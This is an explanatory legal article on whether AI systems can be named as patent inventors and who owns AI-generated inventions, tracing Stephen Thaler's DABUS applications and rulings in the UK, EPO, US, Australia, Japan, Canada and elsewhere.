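# Inventorship and ownership of AI-generated discoveries under patent law

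## How a patent arises and who owns it first

A patent is a time-limited legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant patents country by country, usually to companies, but the right to apply for one begins with the inventor, the person who devised the invention. Almost every court and patent office that has ruled on the question requires the inventor to be human. For a long time this requirement hardly mattered, because only humans could invent. AI systems now design new chemical compounds and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If such a system supplies the inventive idea itself, there may be no legal inventor from whom a company can acquire the right to a patent in the usual way.

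### What the owner gets

The TRIPS Agreement, a treaty among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), sets the minimum rights that a patent must give its owner. The owner of a patent on a product can prevent others from making, using, selling or importing it. The owner of a patent on a process can prevent others from using the process or selling products made directly by it. These rights only let the owner stop others. The owner may still need permission to make the patented product, because someone else may hold a patent on one of its parts. A laptop can involve hundreds of inventions, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights.

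A patent's scope depends on its claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not do without permission. The description can discuss many ideas, but the applicant (the person or company asking for the patent) must specify in the claims what the patent would cover. A team with a new heart drug might claim the molecule, a way of manufacturing it, and a tablet that contains it. Inventorship also depends on the claims. A chemist who contributed only to a part of the project that no claim covers is not an inventor of that patent, and different claims in one patent can have different inventors.

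TRIPS requires a patent term of at least 20 years from the filing date, and countries generally grant 20. The patent is in force for less time than that because the term starts before an examiner has decided whether to grant it. Owners generally have to pay renewal fees to keep the patent from lapsing early. Some countries extend the term for products, especially medicines, that needed regulatory approval before they could be sold.

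There is no world patent. An applicant can file one international application that counts as an application in many countries, and a regional body such as the European Patent Office (EPO) can act for a group of countries, but each office decides under its own law. The question of whether an AI can be an inventor has therefore come up repeatedly. Stephen Thaler, who owns an AI system called DABUS, submitted much the same applications to more than a dozen offices, naming DABUS as the inventor.

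The applicant gives up secrecy in return for exclusivity. Many offices publish an application 18 months after filing, and anyone may use what the patent describes once it expires. The usual justification, which WIPO repeats, is that any number of people can use knowledge once it is public, so without protection copiers would pay nothing towards the research and inventors would tend to keep valuable findings to themselves.

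### What an invention has to satisfy

The subject matter must be eligible for a patent. TRIPS requires countries to offer patents for products and processes in all fields of technology, but it lets them exclude some subject matter, such as methods of medical treatment. Many countries also refuse patents on scientific theories, mathematical methods and discoveries of natural substances.

The invention must be new compared with the prior art, which is everything made public before the filing date. In many countries this includes the inventor's own conference talks, although some allow a grace period, usually of six to twelve months.

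An invention must involve an inventive step, which US law calls non-obviousness. This means it must not have been obvious to the skilled person, an imagined ordinary worker in the field. It must also have some industrial use, which is rarely a problem.

Finally, the application must disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for the skilled person to carry it out.

All of these conditions concern the invention, not who or what made it. According to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), a survey of national laws and rulings, the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal accepted in 2021 that how an invention came about does not affect whether it is patentable. The human being becomes relevant through entitlement, the legal basis for an applicant's right to the patent.

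### The chain of title

Lawyers call the route from inventor to patent owner the chain of title. In outline it has four steps.

1. A person devises the invention. In the United States the test is conception, the forming of the complete idea in the mind.
2. The right to seek a patent arises in that person. This needs no form and no fee.
3. The right may pass to someone else. A statute may give an employee's invention to the employer, or the inventor may sign the right away by contract, before or after making the invention.
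4. Whoever now holds the right applies. The application includes a designation of inventor, the formal statement of who the inventor is, and an applicant who is someone else must explain how the right reached them. If the invention meets the other conditions, the office grants the patent to the applicant.

The UK Supreme Court gave the clearest judicial account of these steps in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), which decided the two applications Thaler had filed in Britain in 2018. Under section 7 of the Patents Act 1977, a patent may be granted to the inventor, to someone who already owned the invention when it was made, by law or by an earlier agreement, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". The court read those last words as making the list exhaustive. An employer or a buyer can qualify, but only by claiming through an inventor.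 The European Patent Convention gives the right to "the inventor or his successor in title", and WIPO found similar wording in the laws of Brazil, China, South Korea and many other countries.

Officials check little of this. The British office presumes that an applicant has the right, and it lacks the resources to investigate every statement about inventors. But an application fails if the papers show a gap in the transfer of the right that the applicant cannot fill, for example when the document transfers the right from A to B and the applicant is C.

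Patent rights did not always start with the inventor. European monarchs once granted monopolies on goods such as salt and playing cards as they pleased, often to favourites at court. The English Statute of Monopolies of 1623 abolished most of these monopolies but spared patents for the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture. In 1791 France went further and treated an invention as its inventor's natural property. Germany, however, started with the applicant until the 1930s and recognised inventions that belonged to a company from the outset. A patent system can therefore operate in a large industrial country without starting from an individual inventor.

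The US Supreme Court case *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), a dispute over an HIV test, illustrates this chain. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow around 1988 and signed an agreement stating that he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then sent him to a small company, Cetus, to learn a technique for copying DNA. To gain access, he signed a second agreement, which stated that he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of that access. Over nine months there, he worked with Cetus employees and devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford later took written assignments from him and his colleagues and obtained three patents. Meanwhile, Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus, and in 2005 Stanford sued Roche for infringement.

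The appeals court for patent cases read Holodniy's first agreement, with Stanford, as a promise to transfer rights later, and his second, with Cetus, as the transfer itself. His share had therefore gone to Cetus, and from Cetus to Roche, before he signed it over to Stanford. Stanford lost because Roche was a co-owner, and a co-owner cannot infringe its own patent. The Supreme Court did not review that reading of the contracts. It considered Stanford's other argument, that a 1980 statute on federally funded research gave the university first claim to the invention, and rejected it by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that rights in an invention belong to the inventor and that, as a general rule, any later interest must trace back to that person. He added that an autoworker does not own the car he builds, but that patent law "has always been different". British law gives employers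 many employee inventions outright, though it too starts with a human inventor.

Inventorship and ownership are therefore separate matters, and much of the confusion about AI comes from conflating them. Inventorship is a fact about the past and does not change. Holodniy remained an inventor of the HIV test whichever company or university held the rights, and since 1934 the main international patent treaty, the Paris Convention, has given inventors a right to be named in the patent. The patent itself is property that can change hands any number of times, so a company can own many patents without having invented anything in the legal sense.

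A fault late in the chain usually means that the right belongs to somebody else, as when Stanford's weak wording left part of the right with Roche. A fault at the first link can leave nobody with the right. Thaler told the British office that he was not the inventor, that DABUS had devised both inventions (a food container and an emergency light beacon) and that he claimed the patents as the machine's owner. The UK Supreme Court held that, on those facts, there was no inventor through whom he could claim. DABUS, as a machine, had no right to transfer, and Thaler had none of his own. The EPO department that first handled his European applications had also concluded that a machine could not transfer any rights to him. Nobody else had a right to the patents either, although the courts assumed that both inventions were new and not obvious. A programmer, or the firm that rented out the computers,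 would have had to show that they devised the inventions themselves or took title from a person who did.

### How much of the inventing was human

Whether the first link exists therefore depends on what the people involved did. WIPO sets out five possibilities, ranging from no AI involvement to no human involvement.

| Level | Who supplies the inventive idea | Does a human count as inventor? |
|---|---|---|
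| Human-only invention | One or more people | Yes |
| Human invention, assisted by AI | People; the AI system gathers data or checks a solution | Yes |
| Joint human-AI invention | People and the AI system, both substantially | Yes, for the human part |
| AI invention, assisted by a human | The AI system; people pose the problem or run routine experiments | No |
| AI-only invention | The AI system, without even a human's signal to start | No |

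An AI-assisted invention is one made with AI to which a human contributed enough to count as an inventor, while an AI-generated invention lacks such a contribution. On WIPO's scale, the dividing line falls between joint inventions and AI inventions with human help. In WIPO's example of ordinary assistance, a researcher has a deep-learning system collect everything known about existing cancer drugs and their side effects, then works out a better drug herself. If she had instead described the disease, let the system propose the molecule and sent it for routine testing, the invention would be AI-generated, even though choosing the problem and testing the answer are a large part of what scientists do.

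Real projects are harder to classify than the table suggests. One person may pick the problem while others train the model, run it and check its output, and whether any of them is an inventor will depend partly on how the applicant words the claims. What the applicant asserts also matters. Thaler never argued that he had invented the container himself using DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool, and the UK Supreme Court remarked that the outcome might well have been different if he had.

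WIPO dismisses the AI-only case, saying that systems that would start inventing with no human signal "are still inconceivable" and that only narrow AI, trained for specific tasks, exists today. Both remarks date from the 2023 version of the document, and the secretariat kept them in the August 2026 update. But general-purpose models that write software, draft contracts and prove theorems are not narrow in any useful sense, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 make "inconceivable" hard to defend.

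On 24 November, OpenAI released a paper claiming that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This would mean that the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 2.25, and that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that this contradicts the long-standing conjecture that such tables can be multiplied almost as fast as they can be written down, and that the proof is partly machine-checked. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), an unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts in the paper's collection. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 research questions, and the results OpenAI selected had taken about three hours of computing each, on average. People chose the questions, so if these results were inventions,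 they would belong with the AI inventions that had human help.

On its way to 9/4, the model in the same paper also proved a new bound for the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different, settling a question open since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody had asked for this result and nobody at OpenAI noticed it; two outside mathematicians found it when they read the published proof. A human had still started the run, so even this result does not meet WIPO's strict definition of AI-only invention. Most countries do not patent mathematics, so neither result is likely to raise the question of who the inventor is at a patent office, but a catalyst or an antibody found in the same way would.

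### What the law is and what it should be

Arguments about AI inventors tend to mix the question of who counts as an inventor and who has the right to a patent under current statutes with the question of what those statutes should provide. The UK Supreme Court answered only the first. Whether advances made by autonomous machines should be patentable, and whether the word "inventor" should include machines, were in its view policy issues about incentives and how much exclusivity the public should grant in exchange for disclosure. The court acknowledged that progress in AI may have made these issues more important since Thaler filed his applications.

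Thaler's defeat is therefore not a finding that AI-generated inventions deserve no protection. The opposite mistake, which is at least as common, is to argue that DABUS must be an inventor because companies need a reason to invest in AI. That argument supports changing the statute but doesn't show what it currently means. Judges do sometimes interpret an unclear word in light of a law's purpose, and an Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor on roughly that ground, but that decision was overturned on appeal. The British judges saw no room for such an interpretation. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing wrote, in a passage that the Supreme Court adopted, that Parliament did not have thinking machines in mind when it passed the 1977 Act, whether or not they could invent at the time, and that granting patents for their inventions would require an amendment.

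## Applications that named a machine as inventor

### DABUS and its two inventions

The case law on machine inventors all comes from Stephen Thaler's patent applications, which WIPO describes as the only concrete case so far of anyone claiming an AI system as inventor. The rulings therefore all concern the same system and the same two products.

Thaler, an American technologist, built DABUS. The name stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). At its simplest, the system consists of two neural networks, programs whose output depends on the strengths of many numerical connections. The first network is trained on examples of things that already exist, which sets the strengths of its connections. The system then disturbs those connections, and the network produces distorted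 variations on its training examples. The second network compares each variation with the training data, scores how new it is, and turns the disturbance up or down.

A full-scale version can contain thousands of networks, each representing a concept such as "warmth" or "enjoyment". The networks link into chains (warm food can lead to enjoyment), and the process stops when a chain reaches a concept that counts as especially important. WIPO took this description of Thaler's machine from Ryan Abbott, a University of Surrey professor who was also one of Thaler's lawyers in Britain, so it is not an independent account.

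The food container's shape is based on fractal geometry, the study of patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales, and the emergency beacon flashes in a new way to attract attention. Even by Abbott's account, a person chose DABUS's goal, which was to look out for things that could prevent death rather than to design an emergency light. Abbott says DABUS then arrived at the light by combining a flashing mechanism with the need to be noticed.

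Thaler filed first in Britain and at the EPO, in October and November 2018, because both let applicants name the inventor after filing. He named DABUS in July 2019. In September 2019 he combined both products in one international application. In the space for the inventor, he entered the name DABUS, an address in Missouri, and a statement that an artificial intelligence had generated the invention autonomously. The application went through the international stage normally because the treaty leaves it to the national offices to deal with an inventor's name that is missing or defective.

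The campaign calls itself the Artificial Inventor Project. The UK Supreme Court described its aim as establishing that AI systems can make inventions and that their owners can obtain the patents. Thaler was therefore bringing test cases, and he did not name a person as inventor even when an office gave him the chance. In the European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the appeal over the food container, the Legal Board of Appeal found that the department that first handled the application was unjustified in refusing it before Thaler's time for naming a person ran out. The Board let the refusal stand because he still maintained on appeal that DABUS was the inventor and would evidently have done the same with more time.

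### Did DABUS invent anything by itself?

Thaler maintained that neither he nor anyone else met the traditional criteria for inventorship, and most courts assumed he was right. Fieldfisher's *Supreme Court rules that an AI machine is not an inventor* explains that the British judges proceeded as if DABUS had created both products, and so dealt only with the law. In Japan, the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) noted that neither side disputed the machine's autonomy. The EPO's board set aside the general question of whether an AI system can develop an invention without human direction. None of these bodies needed to test Thaler's account, since each would refuse his application even if it were true, so their rulings are not evidence that DABUS invented anything.

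Some courts and scholars did question whether DABUS had invented anything on its own. The Seoul Administrative Court said in June 2023 that no substantiated data showed the existence of an AI that could decide and act without algorithms or data supplied by humans. No system trained by people could pass that test, however little they contributed to a particular result. Josef Drexl and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition had argued more narrowly in 2021 that the one judgment accepting DABUS as inventor rested largely on unverified assumptions about what AI in general, and DABUS in particular, could do. Rita Matulionyte argued that humans contribute too much to such systems for anyone to call them autonomous. In June 2025 a Swiss court found that Thaler's own part in training and using DABUS, and in recognising what it had produced, was enough to make him the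 inventor.

The products also may not have deserved patents. The British courts did not examine this question, but India's patent office did, and in April 2026 it held that Thaler had not overcome its objection that the claimed subject matter lacked an inventive step. The application would have faced that objection in India even if it had named a human inventor.

These doubts are a reason not to cite DABUS as proof that machines can invent. But DABUS produced its results by 2018, so the doubts have little bearing on what the general-purpose models of 2026 can do.

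### Why the applications failed

The American judgment has the simplest reasoning. The US Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, where the Supreme Court had read "individual" in a different statute as ordinarily meaning a human being. The court found nothing in the Patent Act to suggest that Congress meant anything else. The Act also uses "himself" and "herself" for inventors and requires them to make a sworn statement or declaration. The judges saw "no ambiguity", as quoted by JD Supra, a legal news service, so they looked no further than the text. They said they were not ruling on inventions that people make with the help of AI. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April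 2023.

The UK Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, a term that could arguably include a machine. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that the deviser must be a natural person, and Lord Kitchin wrote that DABUS "is not a person, let alone a natural person". IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) explains that the court based its conclusion on the structure and content of the sections on who may receive a patent and how an applicant must name the inventor.

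Even Lord Justice Birss, the only judge to side with Thaler in Britain's Court of Appeal, accepted that DABUS could never be an inventor. He would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed had devised the products, and in Birss's view the patent office was not entitled to ask whether that belief was correct in law. He differed from the majority on how far the office may check what an applicant states on the form.

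The judge at first instance had reasoned that an inventor must be human because an inventive step requires mental activity, of which only humans are capable. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because whether a step is inventive depends on what the skilled person would have found obvious, regardless of what happened in the real inventor's mind.

New Zealand law uses the same phrase, "actual deviser", but Thaler had a better textual argument there because Parliament had removed direct references to "persons" from the relevant provisions in 2013. The High Court reviewed the country's patent statutes back to 1860 and the official note that accompanied the 2013 bill. Parliament had made the change to stop people who merely imported an invention from counting as its inventors, and had not been thinking about machines.

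Although Israeli law does not require a patent applicant to name an inventor, the Tel Aviv-Jaffa District Court held on 31 December 2025 that the word "inventor" normally refers to a human. The judge accepted that a broader literal reading was arguable, but found it difficult, if not impossible, to fit with the rest of the statute, and saw no purpose or policy that required it.

#### Legal capacity

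Other rulings rest on legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties. The EPO's board began with two English dictionaries that define an inventor as a person. It then reasoned that the European Patent Convention gives the right to the patent to the inventor, who must therefore be able to hold a right. The rules on naming the inventor exist to protect the inventor's rights, to help them claim any compensation that national law provides, and to show where the applicant's title comes from. Naming a machine serves none of these purposes. Because the Convention is a treaty, a later agreement or practice among its members could have changed the meaning of "inventor", but the board found none. The English Court of Appeal had ruled against Thaler, and Australia, where a judge had just ruled for him, is not a member. The parallel decision on the beacon, the European Patent Office's *J 0009/20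 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021), reached the same result.

India's patent office adopted similar reasoning when it refused Thaler's application on 15 April 2026. It held that an inventor must be able to hold patent rights, assign them and make the declarations that the statute requires, and that DABUS can do none of these. On the same day, the office rejected an outsider's opposition to the application, partly because Indian law does not let outsiders object before grant on the ground that the inventor is a machine. The Chinese patent office had likewise held in January 2024 that an inventor must be both a natural person and a subject of civil law.

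Thaler accepted from the outset that machines have no legal personality and cannot own property. "Machines should not own patents," he told the EPO in 2019. But he argued that inventing is a matter of fact, judged by who or what came up with the idea, and that a machine can invent without having any rights.

Lack of legal capacity explains why DABUS fails, but not why an inventor has to be human, since companies have legal capacity and most patent systems do not allow them to be inventors either. The German patent office had to add earlier case law that excluded companies. If a legislature ever gave AI systems legal personality, the capacity objection would disappear, but the American objection based on the word "individual" would remain.

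#### The structure of the statute

In January 2025, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court considered the Patent Act as a whole and reached a conclusion that went further than the European one. It reasoned that the Act creates the patent right, rather than merely recognising a natural right, and also creates the earlier "right to be granted a patent". That earlier right can arise under only two provisions. One gives it to the person who makes an invention, and the other lets an employer hold it from the start when an employee, who must be a human being, makes the invention at work. The court found no provision for an invention made by anything else, and no procedure for granting a patent on one.

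On application forms, Japanese law calls for either a *shimei* (a person's full name) or a *meishō* (the name of an organisation) for the applicant, but only a *shimei* for the inventor. This also suggests that an inventor must be a person.

Thaler replied that the Act does not exclude AI inventions, and that its drafters could not have excluded something they had never imagined. The court answered that a statutory right does not exist just because the statute fails to rule it out. It concluded that Japan grants patents only for "inventions" with human inventors. The EPO's board, by contrast, saw the obstacle in entitlement, not in the invention itself. Thaler loses under either view, but a reform would have to change different rules in Japan and Europe. SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law body, reported that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026, making the High Court's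 ruling binding on the parties.

#### Leaving it to the legislature

Nearly all these courts added that any change should come from lawmakers. The English High Court said it could not legislate "no matter how great the policy need". The Seoul High Court held in May 2024 that reading AI into the word "inventor" would exceed the limits of legitimate interpretation. The Japanese judges, who gave the fullest reasons, said that whether to protect AI inventions is a question of industrial policy with international aspects, and that a legislature might well decide that such patents should differ in content from ordinary ones. A court can only admit AI inventions to the patent system on its existing terms.

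That is a good reason for caution, but a court cannot decide a case on deference alone. A judge who thinks the statute already covers machines does not take over anyone else's role by saying so. This is roughly what happened in Australia.

### The Australian ruling and its reversal

The Australian patent office rejected Thaler's application in February 2021. Under the Patents Act 1990, a patent may go only to a person who is the inventor or who acquires the right in one of a few listed ways. The office read "inventor" as excluding machines, so it could not identify anyone eligible.

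On 30 July 2021 the Federal Court of Australia overturned that decision, becoming the first court to accept an AI system as an inventor. The judge reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, which can refer to a person or a thing, as "dishwasher" can mean a kitchen worker or an appliance. He noted that the Act did not expressly exclude AI systems. Courts had let the meaning of "invention" develop as technology changed, and he saw no reason to treat "inventor" differently. He also thought his reading reflected what was already happening in research. In his view, DABUS could be the inventor without owning anything, and Thaler could hold the patent.

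Supporters praised the judgment for reading the Act in light of its purpose. Drexl and his colleagues objected that it accepted claims about the technology without scrutiny and failed to address the consequences of treating something without legal capacity as an inventor.

In April 2022 the Full Federal Court, which hears appeals from single judges, reversed the ruling. The Act does not define "inventor". The first judge took this as leaving room for machines, but the appeal judges read the Act as relying on a meaning already settled in earlier cases, the person responsible for the inventive concept. They said that the law of entitlement is based on an invention "arising from the mind of a natural person or persons", and that patents reward human endeavour. On this view, "inventor" is an agent noun that can refer to a machine in ordinary English, but that does not determine its meaning in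 the Act.

Thaler then asked the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, for permission to appeal, but it refused. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasons. One paragraph of the WIPO survey mistakenly says that the High Court overturned the 2021 ruling, though another gives the history correctly. The Australian patent office's manual now tells examiners that an inventor must be human.

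### The South African patent

Thaler holds one patent that names DABUS as the inventor. South Africa granted it in July 2021, days before the Australian judgment, and news reports often pair the two. The Australian judge heard argument and gave reasons, whereas the South African office issued its patent without substantive examination. The entry in the official journal repeats Thaler's own wording about a machine that generated the invention autonomously, and it contains no reasoning for another court to follow. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone made a decision of principle, although two scholars, Donrich Thaldar and Meshandren Naidoo, implied otherwise when they called the grant "progressive and pro-science".

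In Singapore, Thaler's application naming DABUS as the inventor also passed the formalities check, in October 2022. It was abandoned in September 2023 and never led to a patent.

### Where each jurisdiction stands

The table gives the most important ruling in each jurisdiction on whether a machine can be an inventor. "None listed" means that WIPO mentioned no later appeal in its August 2026 survey.

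| Jurisdiction | Date | Body | Machine as inventor? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | April 2022 | Full Federal Court | No | Final; High Court refused leave |
| Brazil | August 2022 | Patent office's lawyers | No (legal opinion) | None listed |
| Canada | June 2025 | Commissioner of Patents | No | Appeal filed; no reported judgment |
| China | January 2024 | Patent office review panel | No | Lawsuit filed; no reported judgment |
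| EPO | December 2021 | Legal Board of Appeal | No | Final on this point |
| Germany | June 2024 | Federal Court of Justice | No | Final on this point |
| India | April 2026 | Patent office | No | None listed |
| Israel | December 2025 | Tel Aviv-Jaffa District Court | No | None listed |
| Japan | January 2025 | Intellectual Property High Court | No | Final since March 2026 |
| New Zealand | March 2023 | High Court | No | None listed |
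| Saudi Arabia | January 2024 | Intellectual property authority | No | None listed |
| Singapore | – | – | No ruling | Abandoned in September 2023 |
| South Africa | July 2021 | Patent office | Yes, unexamined | Patent granted |
| South Korea | May 2024 | Seoul High Court | No | None listed |
| Switzerland | June 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | No | None listed |
| United Kingdom | December 2023 | Supreme Court | No | Final |
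| United States | August 2022 | Federal Circuit | No | Final; Supreme Court declined to hear it |

Two court cases still appear to be open. In Canada, the Patent Appeal Board, which reviews disputed applications, recommended refusal, and the Commissioner of Patents agreed on 5 June 2025. Thaler appealed to the Federal Court on 5 December 2025. His main ground, according to Lenczner Slaght's *DABUS Down, Not Done* (2025), is that the Commissioner was wrong to read "inventor" as meaning a natural person. Dale & Lessmann's *AI Inventor Coming To Canada* (2026) covered the challenge in February, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026. In China, Thaler sued after the patent office's review panel upheld the refusal of his application in January 2024. WIPO recorded that lawsuit in August 2026 without giving an outcome. If he won either case, it would be the only reasoned decision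 in favour of a machine inventor that has not been overturned.

### Thaler's policy arguments

Thaler also argued that excluding machines as inventors is bad policy. He told the EPO that fewer companies would invest in AI systems capable of inventing if they could not patent the results. The Federal Circuit dismissed the argument as speculative. The Japanese court did not deny that incentives matter, but it doubted that simply adding AI inventions to the present system would encourage invention and help industry, which is the stated aim of Japan's Patent Act.

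The EPO's board answered more practically that it knew of no case law preventing the owner or user of a machine involved in the inventive work from naming himself as inventor. If that is right, investors may lose very little from the rule against machine inventors. The incentive argument also depends on the factual question of whether any human had done enough to be an inventor, and Thaler had deliberately conceded that none had.

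In the American case, Thaler relied on the usual bargain of disclosure in return for exclusivity, and the Federal Circuit gave this argument the same short answer. At the EPO, he instead claimed that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The board found no such right in the Convention. Inventors can ask the office not to publish their names, and an outsider cannot have a wrong name corrected without the consent of the person wrongly named. The board said an applicant may credit a machine in the description, since the rules neither require nor forbid it. But when Thaler put such a statement into a later application, an EPO examining division told him in March 2023 that it was irrelevant to understanding the invention and should be removed.

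Thaler's argument about honesty is the hardest to answer. He said that if the form accepts only human names, applicants with an AI-generated invention will name a human who did not invent it. In Japan he added that this false patent would be safe from one kind of challenge. The person with the real right to an invention can normally challenge a patent obtained by someone who misappropriated it, but no such person exists when a machine did the inventing. The court accepted that these could be regarded as problems with the existing law and left them to the legislature.

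The EPO board's suggestion that owners can name themselves doesn't answer this objection, because an owner in Thaler's position would be signing an untrue statement. Patent offices rarely check inventorship, so an applicant who didn't mention the machine would probably never be questioned. Thaler's openness counted against him when, after losing in the UK Supreme Court, he tried to name himself as inventor on a related application. The British patent office refused, citing "clear evidence on file" that he had never believed he was the inventor.

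## Claiming a patent as the owner of the machine

Even a court that accepted DABUS as an inventor would still have needed a reason to grant the patent to Thaler. He argued that he owned the machine and therefore owned whatever it invented. When that argument failed, he named himself as the inventor, and this time the results varied by jurisdiction.

### Accession

Accession is a doctrine of property law, Roman in origin, that gives the owner of a thing whatever the thing produces. A farmer who owns a cow, for example, also owns its calf. The doctrine suited Thaler because it requires no transfer, and his machine could not own an invention or sign one over to him.

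In Britain, Thaler based his accession argument on section 7 of the Patents Act, which allows a patent to go to someone who owned the invention when it was made, "by virtue of any enactment or rule of law". He argued that accession is such a rule, and that an invention is a kind of property from the moment it exists, since the Act describes some inventions as belonging to an employer. He also argued that the container and the beacon were the expected fruits of DABUS, which was designed to make inventions, and that he was the first person to possess them.

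The UK Supreme Court held that "the invention" in section 7 means an invention devised by a person, so there was no invention under the Act for Thaler to own. It also held that the doctrine of accession concerns tangible property that produces more tangible property. By Thaler's own account, DABUS had produced concepts for devices and descriptions of how to put them into practice, and Lord Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending the doctrine to those.

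In the Canadian Patent Office's *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025), Thaler disputed the second answer. He began with a 1928 case about who owned the crops on transferred farmland, then gave modern examples of property that yields something intangible: a business owns its goodwill as much as its machinery, and whoever owns bitcoin-mining equipment owns the coins. The office conceded that an intangible asset can be property, but replied that people's efforts create goodwill, and that the bitcoin network's software issues the coins and pays them to the equipment's owner for services.

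The bitcoin reply draws a fine distinction, and someone may yet find a better example. That would not help much, because the office also had a more basic objection, that the right to a patent in Canada comes only from the Patent Act and its rules, neither of which provides for accession. The calf is also a poor comparison because owning one does not stop the neighbours from breeding their own, whereas a patent would let Thaler stop anyone in the country from making a container of that shape, including people who had never heard of DABUS. He could keep the machine's output to himself without a patent, but only a statute could give him the right he wanted against the public.

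Accession would also have had an odd effect when a machine's user was not its owner. Thaler built, owned and ran DABUS, so nobody had to choose between those roles in his case. But if a chemist rented time on another company's model, her results would belong to that company under accession unless a contract provided otherwise.

### Employers, successors and representatives

In Canada, Thaler also compared DABUS to an employee whose inventions belong to the employer, arguing that the application could list DABUS as the inventor while the right went to him. The Canadian office answered that he did not employ DABUS and that every case he cited involved a human employee. It also found it hard to see how DABUS could be both his employee and his property. His theory would create two classes of inventor, humans who start with rights and machines that could never have any, and the office found no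 sign that Parliament intended this.

In September 2021, late in his first European appeal, Thaler offered the EPO an alternative request that identified no person as inventor and claimed his right by succession, as "the owner and creator of DABUS". In reasons that Just Patent Law's *J 8/20* (2022) reproduces, the Legal Board of Appeal accepted that the duty to name an inventor arguably does not apply when there is no human inventor to protect, but it did not accept ownership of the machine as the source of his right. Thaler still had to state where his right came from, and since he was not claiming to be the inventor, he had to be an inventor's successor in title.

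Succession means that an existing right passes from one holder to another. DABUS had never held a right, so Thaler could not become its successor by creating and owning the machine. He couldn't rely on national property law either. The board said that even if British or Australian law let people acquire an invention by possessing it, that rule would apply to domestic applications, not European ones.

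The board recognized that this might leave some patentable inventions with nobody entitled to them. One possible solution was to treat the statement about the origin of the right as a formality too minor to justify refusing protection. The board declined because doing so would have meant ignoring an express requirement of the Convention. It also knew of no unrelated application in which the problem had come up.

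Canadian law has a broader category, the inventor's "legal representative", which covers heirs, executors and people who acquire the right by transfer. In 2021 the Canadian patent office suggested that Thaler might file a statement as the legal representative of DABUS, and in July 2022 he filed an affidavit saying he was. Three years later the Commissioner of Patents rejected that claim, again because DABUS had no right to pass on. Thaler is still making the argument in his appeal to the Federal Court. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght, he is asking the court to confirm that he is entitled to DABUS's intellectual property as its representative and owner. The firm thinks the court is unlikely to grant everything he asks for.

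### Naming Thaler as the inventor

Thaler had the simpler option of naming himself as the inventor, which he adopted gradually. When the EPO (2024) refused his second application for the food container, its examiners listed six versions of the inventor's designation. One from August 2022 named "Stephen L. Thaler by virtue of being the owner of the AI system". On 22 December 2023, two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, he filed new forms in Britain and at the EPO that gave only his name, but he attached an addendum explaining that DABUS had made the invention.

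The table sets out the versions that named Thaler and reached a court or an appeal board. The German phrases are in translation.

| Place and year of ruling | Entry on the form | Added elsewhere in the papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 | Thaler | DABUS "conceived of the present invention"; Thaler is "not an inventor under traditional criteria" | Refused |
| EPO, 2026 | Thaler | The same statements | Refused |
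| EPO, 2026 | Thaler | Thaler "had caused" DABUS "to conceive of the invention" | Refused |
| EPO, 2026 | Thaler, who caused DABUS to generate the invention (in German) | Nothing | Refused |
| EPO, 2026 | Thaler | Nothing | Too late to be considered |
| Germany, 2024 | Thaler | An artificial intelligence called DABUS created the invention | Refused |
| Germany, 2024 | Thaler, who caused DABUS to generate the invention | Nothing | Accepted |
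| Switzerland, 2025 | Thaler | Nothing | Accepted |

#### Britain

The British case concerned a divisional application, which an applicant splits off from an earlier "parent" application to keep the parent's filing date. The patent office had refused the divisional application because of Thaler's earlier denials. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales upheld the refusal on a narrower ground.

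Thaler said that his view of the facts had not changed, only his understanding of the law after the Supreme Court's judgment. The judge found this illogical, since the judgment had not changed what makes a human being an inventor. But he accepted that a person's belief can change, so he disregarded the earlier denials and considered only the papers of 22 December 2023. Those papers were enough to defeat the application, because the form named Thaler as the inventor while the addendum credited DABUS with conceiving the invention independently and recognising that it was new.

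The office may not investigate a plausible statement about who the inventor is, but it may reject one that is "obviously defective", and the judge held that Thaler's statement was. He compared it to one in which an applicant lists himself and a Dr X as inventors, then adds that Dr X devised the invention and that he is only the employer. Thaler argued that nobody yet knew how much a human must contribute when AI is involved, so he could reasonably believe he was the inventor because he had trained, prompted or owned the system, or had been the first person to appreciate its output. The judge left that question open, since Thaler's own addendum had identified DABUS as the deviser, whatever the right test was.

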